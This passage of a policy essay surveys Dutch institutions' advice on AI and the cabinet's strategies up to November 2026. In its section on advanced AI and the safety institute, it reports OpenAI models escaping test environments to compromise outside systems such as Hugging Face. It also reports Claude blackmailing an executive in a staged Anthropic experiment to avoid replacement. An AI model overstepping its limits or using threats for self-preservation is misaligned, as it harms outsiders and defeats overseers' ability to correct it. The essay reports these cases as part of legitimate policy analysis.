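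Most of them rejected a complete ban on generative AI because they feared it would isolate Dutch science internationally and waste an opportunity. A few still wanted to work out a future with such a ban, because comparing it with the other futures could sharpen the discussion.

The institute published its conclusions in the autumn as *Regie over AI in de wetenschap* ("Control over AI in science"). *Diepe verdeeldheid over generatieve ai in de wetenschap* (Monterie, 2026), a report for the trade publication Computable, described the experts as strongly divided over the role generative AI should play. They differed on whether science should speed up or slow down, how closely it should work with companies, and whether to invest in digital infrastructure nationally or through Europe. The futures in the final report range from limited use of AI, with a legal ban on irresponsible uses, to a science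 reorganised around the technology.

The institute did not choose between them, but named seven areas in which administrators and policymakers have to make choices: research integrity, training, publishing, funding, how universities reward researchers, relations with society and business, and technical infrastructure. It welcomed work on guidelines but considered rules for AI insufficient, because careers, funding and publishing were already under strain before AI arrived. It warned that these choices will no longer be available if nobody makes them soon.

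The institute's own interviews support that warning. *AI in de wetenschap 5*, a Rathenau Instituut article of October 2026, draws on interviews with ten mathematicians and physicists at Dutch universities. Most used commercial models such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, often on subscriptions they paid for themselves. They used AI in nearly every phase of research, and in a few cases relied on it to find mistakes when reviewing other people's papers. Some were trying out sets of agents that refine a research question, generate data, write code and help with the article. Their reasons for using AI included pressure to publish and competition with a handful of rivals abroad. Ten interviews cannot show how common this is, but these scientists were already moving towards the accelerating future, with tools from foreign companies, before anyone had decided that it was the right one.

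In May 2026, the Rathenau Instituut called for urgent guidelines on AI in science, according to *Rathenau warns against irresponsible AI use in science* in Delta, a publication for readers at Delft University of Technology. The institute was concerned about integrity, independence and reliability, and about a sharp rise in fake articles written with AI.

### What citizens think

Experts chose the values in most of this work, so the institute is also holding citizen dialogues on the digital future from 2025 to 2027. Project leader Willemine Willems described much discomfort and resistance in an interim view in September 2026, according to *Burgerdialogen tonen ongemak over digitale toekomst* (van Trigt, 2026), an article in the public administration magazine Binnenlands Bestuur. The institute wants policymakers and administrators to take these concerns seriously.

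Dialogues like these can bring out why people object to a technology, which surveys often miss. Measuring how many people in the country share those objections still requires a survey.

### How well the 2017 list has held up

*Urgent Upgrade* looked five to ten years ahead, to between 2022 and 2027. This is a fair period to judge because ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and AI agents became widely used after that.

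AI was on the list, but most of the examples were about software that measures people, sorts them and acts on the result. Generative AI also writes articles, code and letters. Some of the 2017 concerns apply directly to generative AI. Kool and colleagues worried that public services were coming to depend on self-learning software from private companies, and that two doctors might reach different diagnoses because they used different systems. Their heading "control over technology" covers unpredictable behaviour and unclear responsibility, which are among the main problems with AI agents today.

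The largest gap in the 2017 table is that none of its seven value headings covers whether people can still trust what they read. Reliability is now one of the institute's main concerns about AI in science, and a problem such as large numbers of convincing fake articles would have been hard to place in the table.

The other headings have lasted, but this also means little because "autonomy" and "human dignity" are broad enough to fit almost any technology. Facial recognition is a better test. The team had biometrics on its list in 2017 and warned in 2018 that facial recognition was missing from the political agenda. The EU restricted police use of facial recognition in the AI Act of 2024. The method worked as it should in this case, because the researchers noticed that politicians were not dealing with a technology that already existed.

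The institute has a partial answer to the criticism that it starts from what is already visible. It regards generative AI as a technology that scientists, policymakers and institutions help to shape through the choices they make now, rather than as an autonomous force. On that view, knowing what to protect matters more than predicting the next system. The Rathenau Instituut also acknowledged that the Netherlands pays too little attention to the medium and long term, and it used backcasting to try to address this.

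But backcasting also overlooks some possible futures, because it starts from the ones people want. In all three versions of 2040, human researchers remain responsible and AI does more or less what they ask. The March discussion also included some experts' view that generative AI had already reached its limits. That view was wrong, as by October OpenAI was publishing one solution after another to mathematical problems.

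This also affects how the institute treats loss of control. In 2017, "control over technology" meant that people should be able to understand an algorithm and hold someone responsible for it. In the 2026 study, the danger is that universities and policymakers lose their say over science through their own indecision. Neither study centres on the possibility that an advanced AI system might resist correction or pursue goals that nobody gave it. The institutional check from *Urgent Upgrade* would be a good place to start on that problem, since someone would have to establish which Dutch body, if any, is responsible for it.

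## The WRR's advice on AI and what governments did with it

In June 2018, the cabinet asked the WRR how AI would affect public values and whether the government's existing policy instruments were adequate. The WRR delivered its report, *Opgave AI* ("The AI task"), to Prime Minister Mark Rutte on 5 November 2021. The cabinet had published its first AI strategy two years earlier.

The Rathenau Instituut had grouped the ethical problems of digital technology under seven headings. Prins and colleagues doubted that anyone could draw up such a list for AI in advance. They expected AI to affect safety, freedom, the rule of law and much else, mostly in ways nobody could yet foresee. They therefore looked at how societies had coped with earlier technologies of the same kind.

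### AI as a system technology

The WRR calls this kind of technology a "system technology". A system technology is found everywhere, keeps improving, and makes complementary innovation possible, meaning new inventions that build on it. The WRR lists the steam engine, electricity, the combustion engine and the computer as earlier examples. Electricity reached nearly every home and factory, generators and grids improved for decades, and people used it to invent the refrigerator and the radio.

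The historical argument is that AI stayed in the laboratory for decades after a summer project at Dartmouth College founded the field in 1956, and moved into companies and public services on a large scale only after 2010. That move began a long period of "embedding", in which society and the technology adapt to each other. Cars, for example, needed paved roads, filling stations, driving tests, insurance and traffic law.

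Prins and colleagues concluded that embedding had involved the same five tasks each time. They made two recommendations for each task, and the table lists one of the two.

| Task | Shift the WRR wanted | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Demystification | From images of AI to understanding | Set up algorithm registers and evaluate them regularly |
| Contextualisation | From technology to application | Choose a Dutch "AI identity": the fields in which the country wants to develop and use AI |
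| Engagement | From monologue to dialogue | Strengthen interest groups so that they can help steer the use of AI |
| Regulation | From reaction to direction | Draw up a broad agenda for legislation that also covers mass data collection and monopolies |
| Positioning | From nation to network | Invest in AI diplomacy and in knowledge of AI's security risks |

The reason for the third task is that large companies and governments can afford to adopt a new technology early, while civil society organisations usually get involved later. A system technology therefore tends to increase existing inequalities of power at first.

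Some of the advice was practical. The WRR favoured small government projects, which officials could adjust as they learned, over large IT projects with a fixed delivery date. It also wanted people who work with AI, or are responsible for its use, to prove their skills with a certificate, rather like a driving licence. It warned that an algorithm register is only worthwhile if it starts a conversation with the people the algorithms affect. De Toekomst Kamer later tried to start roughly that kind of conversation with its scenarios.

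### How far the comparison holds

The comparison with electricity explains well why one ministry or one group of experts cannot manage AI, since nobody would have put a single department in charge of everything that runs on it. It also explains why a good model can fail in a bad setting, such as a hospital with poor data or untrained staff.

The comparison with electricity is a weaker guide to how fast AI spreads. Electricity needed cables in every street before households could use it, but AI can reach people through phones, computers and networks they already have. ChatGPT, which came out about a year after *Opgave AI*, needed no new infrastructure in the home. Organisations still take years to change how they work, so the WRR was right about that part of embedding. But its advice to learn patiently from small projects assumed that the technology would not change too much before those projects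 produced lessons.

An AI agent also pursues tasks, and it can choose steps that its developers did not expect. None of the four earlier technologies could do this, so their history offers little guidance on it.

The WRR said that extreme images always surround system technologies. Its examples included the ideas that AI could match or exceed all human abilities, that AI could turn against humanity, and that AI is rational and objective. The WRR worried that exaggerated fear would make people reject a useful technology, and it told the government to be critical of anyone who sketched risky scenarios.

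The warning against hype was sensible, but the list put a forecast about future machines next to a plain error about existing ones. Most of the experts van Belkom had interviewed for STT two years earlier expected general AI to arrive eventually. The WRR itself argued that the effects of a system technology are largely unpredictable, which left it little basis for ruling out the most serious ones.

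The Dutch government soon began to treat general AI as a goal that powerful states and companies were actually pursuing. In a letter published by the Tweede Kamer (2025), the cabinet described a race between the United States and China in which enormous investments were meant to secure a breakthrough such as artificial general intelligence.

### What happened to the coordination centre

The cabinet had asked whether its instruments were adequate, and the WRR answered that they were not. It called for a more solid policy infrastructure, beginning with an AI coordination centre. It also recommended a ministerial committee alongside the centre, because Prins and colleagues thought civil servants could not do this work without political backing.

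This was a stronger version of the working group across ministries that the Rathenau Instituut had proposed in 2017.

The cabinet responded to *Opgave AI* on 7 October 2022, eleven months after receiving it. A parliamentary committee debated the subject in January 2023, and a motion followed in March. None of this led to the centre the WRR had in mind. In June 2026, Laurens Dassen, the leader of the pro-European party Volt, still called the cabinet's approach too fragmented, too noncommittal and too slow. His *Initiatiefnota van het lid Dassen over kunstmatige intelligentie*, a policy paper he submitted to the House as a member, includes a proposal to "finally" set up a council of AI experts. That council would only advise, so it would be a more modest body than the WRR's centre.

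Dassen also described a 2023 motion in which his party, Volt, asked for an analysis of AI's impact on the work of each ministry. Rutte called the idea too bureaucratic, but the House adopted the motion. State Secretary Alexandra van Huffelen then sent a letter that Dassen considered generic, in which she promised to set clear frameworks and watch developments closely. Dassen is not a neutral judge of the reply, but his account matches what researchers had found about cabinet responses in 2004.

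Ministries work together on AI, mostly project by project. Three members of the cabinet signed the 2024 vision on generative AI, and six ministries are paying for a supercomputer in Groningen. A state secretary for digital affairs also represents the subject politically. This covers part of what the WRR wanted, but a state secretary in one ministry has no authority over the others.

### The strategies of 2019 and 2024

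The Strategic Action Plan for AI of October 2019 is now mainly of historical interest. It had three tracks: using the economic and social opportunities of AI; creating the right conditions through research, skills and data; and protecting public values. Van Belkom saw in this plan both an urge to automate and a race to be first.

The next strategy, a government-wide vision on generative AI, followed the release of ChatGPT. Van Huffelen, Adriaansens and Dijkgraaf presented it to the House on 18 January 2024 in *Kamerbrief bij overheidsbrede visie generatieve AI* (2024). The vision described opportunities and risks, and its stated aim was for the technology to serve human well-being, prosperity, sustainability, justice and security. These goals are hard to disagree with, but they leave open what the government should do when two of them conflict.

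AI is also one of six priorities in the Netherlands' Digitalisation Strategy, a joint plan for all of government. NL Digital Government, the government's English-language website on the subject, announced a separate vision on the use of generative models in government for the end of 2026. In September, van Trigt (2026) reported in *Aerdts moet ambities NDS bijstellen* that State Secretary Willemijn Aerdts had to lower the strategy's ambitions because there were no extra funds.

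### The cabinet vision of November 2026

Six weeks later, on 6 November 2026, Aerdts sent parliament a new national strategy, the cabinet's *Kabinetsvisie op Artificial Intelligence* (2026), subtitled "kiezen voor AI voor iedereen" (choosing AI for everyone). It opens by calling AI's development fast and disruptive and says that major changes to the economy, work, government and national security are already under way.

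*Dutch government charts its own AI course with €120 million* (2026), from the innovation news site IO+, describes the three pillars of the cabinet's plan. The cabinet wants to develop AI responsibly, secure access to advanced technology without depending on a few foreign companies, and steer the transition by public values. The EU's AI Act provides the legal framework, but it has become less firm because the EU agreed in May 2026 to postpone rules on high-risk uses by a year, as Dassen pointed out in his paper.

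The cabinet chose five sectors in which it expects AI to benefit both the economy and society: health care, energy, food production, security and high tech. This choice is close to the "AI identity" that the WRR had recommended five years earlier, although the resemblance does not prove that the idea came from the WRR. Companies and researchers are supposed to be able to see from such a choice what will get less attention, but these five sectors are so broad that they exclude little.

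#### Money and institutions

The strategy contains only one sum, €120 million for Dutch participation in a European AI project. The cabinet had already set this money aside in September, and it becomes available in 2027, according to *Cabinet sets out AI plan, seeks partners beyond US and China* (Gore-Langton, 2026). The cabinet writes that infrastructure, talent and research need more "targeted and structural investment" but gives no amounts. Dassen called the plan "a toothless tiger". He has a competing plan to promote, but the cabinet has conceded his main point by calling for investment that it does not fund.

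The most concrete project, an "AI factory" in Groningen, is older than the strategy. It consists of a centre of expertise and a supercomputer, and smaller companies, researchers and public bodies will use it to develop AI. In December 2025, the Ministerie van Economische Zaken (2025), the economic affairs ministry, told the House that the project would cost €202.6 million, with six ministries paying €70.9 million, the region €60 million and the EU €71.7 million. TNO, which forecasts digital technology for the government, belongs to the consortium building the factory, so it also helps to carry out the government's AI policy. The ministry expected the supercomputer to open in late 2027 or early 2028.

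Several other parts of the strategy are still plans:

- In early 2027, the cabinet will say how much computing power the country needs and how it will approach data centres.
- Dutch AI companies should find it easier to raise money through two new bodies that IO+ names: NADI, an agency for disruptive innovation, and the NII, a national investment institution.
- A digital marketplace will offer AI applications that have already been validated, and public bodies will buy more AI together to share the costs.
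- Citizens can give their views on the opportunities and limits of AI on a government website in 2027 and 2028.

The consultation comes after the strategy, so citizens can influence how the government carries it out but had little say in its direction. The Rathenau Instituut's citizen dialogues could at least supply some of the reasons behind people's answers.

#### Dependence on other countries

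The cabinet describes its aim as "open strategic autonomy", meaning that the Netherlands should have enough knowledge and capacity to keep access to critical technology and make its own decisions, without having to produce everything itself. The country's strongest asset is ASML, the Dutch company whose machines chipmakers need to make advanced AI chips.

In the letter, the cabinet names Canada, Japan, Singapore and South Korea as "middle powers" with which it wants to work, alongside other EU countries. It also wants stable relations with the United States and China, and it notes that the Netherlands has joined Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on chips, computing power and AI infrastructure. Membership may secure supplies, but it fits the word "open" better than the word "autonomy", because it ties the Netherlands more closely to the United States, whose technology companies the Netherlands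 wants to depend on less.

That dependence is considerable. The economic affairs ministry cited an estimate that the EU has 5 percent of the world's advanced computing power and the United States 74 percent. The European Commission wants to narrow the gap with five "gigafactories", very large and mostly private data centres for training and running the next generation of models. Countries had to promise money in advance for their own consortia to be considered. As of December 2025, the Dutch cabinet had reserved no money and had left the wider issue to its successor.

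It had some reason for caution. The research firm Ecorys, which studied the question for the ministry, found that a single large site would mainly be useful for training frontier models, which no Dutch company could do yet. Several smaller sites would be enough for running existing models. Dassen wanted the cabinet to join the gigafactory scheme after all. Without the capacity to train frontier models, Dutch users can run AI on Dutch soil but will still get the most capable models from abroad.

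### Advanced AI and the safety institute

The clearest change since *Opgave AI* concerns the risks of advanced systems. In December 2024, the two Dutch intelligence services, AIVD and MIVD, and the national coordinator for counterterrorism and security (NCTV) assessed whether AI could gain control over people by itself. They concluded that this was "for now" no threat to national security and that the chance of it becoming one was "very small". They expected most of the danger to come from people who deliberately misuse AI.

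In 2026, OpenAI models broke out of their test environments during internal cybersecurity evaluations and compromised the systems of other organisations, including the AI platform Hugging Face. In *Vragen van het lid Nicolaï (PvdD)* (2026), Senator Peter Nicolaï of the Party for the Animals asked the cabinet whether this changed the assessment. He also asked which Dutch and European authorities could detect, investigate and, if necessary, immediately stop an AI system that caused danger without any hostile person behind it. The Rathenau Instituut had used the same institutional check for care robots and smart homes, and Nicolaï's question extended it to loss of control.

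Dassen had begun his own paper with an experiment by the AI company Anthropic. Its model Claude, given access to a fictional company's email, threatened to reveal an executive's affair to avoid being replaced. Anthropic had set up the situation deliberately, so the experiment shows what a model can do under pressure but gives little evidence of how often it would happen. The Hugging Face incident is stronger evidence because it harmed real outsiders.

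Prime Minister Rob Jetten responded before the strategy came out. According to Nieuws.nl's *Jetten wil ook AI-veiligheidsinstituut in Nederland* (2026), he said on 17 September that he wanted the Netherlands to have an AI safety institute, as other European countries do. In the November strategy, the cabinet says only that it is exploring such an institute, modelled on Britain's AI Security Institute. An advisory report is due in December 2026.

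Chris Stoffer, leader of the Christian party SGP, had meanwhile asked about warnings from Anthropic researchers, one of whom had resigned and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Aerdts (2026) replied on 26 October in *Antwoord op vragen van het lid Stoffer over de veiligheidsrisico's*, also on behalf of the justice minister. That day, the news aggregator Cedar News' *Kabinet ziet niets in verbod op superintelligente AI* (2026) reported that the cabinet saw no merit in a ban on superintelligent AI, but acknowledged the concerns and did not rule out risks that could disrupt society.

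The cabinet thus takes seriously a possibility that the WRR listed among the extreme images. An institute that can test models would be a reasonable first step, but it would answer Nicolaï's question only if someone also had the power to act on the results.

### Advice from other groups

On the day the new strategy came out, the cabinet also responded to three outside works. It answered two of them in one letter, *Reactie op het AI Deltaplan en het rapport Europe2031* (2026). The National AI Deltaplan, by an initiative called AI Plan, is a strategy with concrete recommendations. Europe2031 is a scenario of what may happen if Europe's AI strategy lacks ambition or falls behind the technology. The cabinet found the same message in both, that the Netherlands and Europe must act now to keep control of their own future.

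Europe2031 is a scenario like those STT writes, but it differs in two ways that probably helped it. It looks about five years ahead instead of several decades, and it argues for a particular course, whereas STT deliberately leaves the conclusion to the reader. A minister can answer an argument more easily than a set of open futures, although STT's scenarios on the algorithm register also drew a long ministerial response.

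The third reply went to the Social and Economic Council (SER). In *Kabinetsreactie op het SER-advies over werk en AI* (2026), the Dutch cabinet says that AI will certainly change the economy and that the question is how to steer the transition responsibly. It also names the quality of work as a concern. The SER has an advantage over researchers here because employers and unions sit on it. If they agree on how to introduce AI at work, they can put much of the agreement into practice themselves.

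In December 2025, the economic affairs ministry cited four recent outside reports to show that the country needed AI infrastructure. Peter Wennink, the former head of ASML, wrote one, and the others came from the state investment company Invest-NL, AI Plan and the AI Coalition for the Netherlands, a network of companies and public organisations. The list did not include the WRR, the Rathenau Instituut or STT. This is understandable, since the decision was about supercomputers and none of the three specialises in them. But the AI Coalition also belongs to the consortium that receives the Groningen subsidy, so it had an interest in the conclusion.

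Members of parliament also make proposals. Those in Dassen's paper of 18 June 2026 include a tax on companies that replace workers with AI, an international treaty modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, and a mechanism in AI chips to check how they are used, which ASML would help to develop. The cabinet replied on 25 September in *Reactie op de initiatiefnota ‘Hoe de politiek richting moet geven aan AI’* (2026), thanking him and agreeing that AI's impact would keep growing. The reply took just over three months, compared with eleven for the WRR's advice, which the cabinet had requested.
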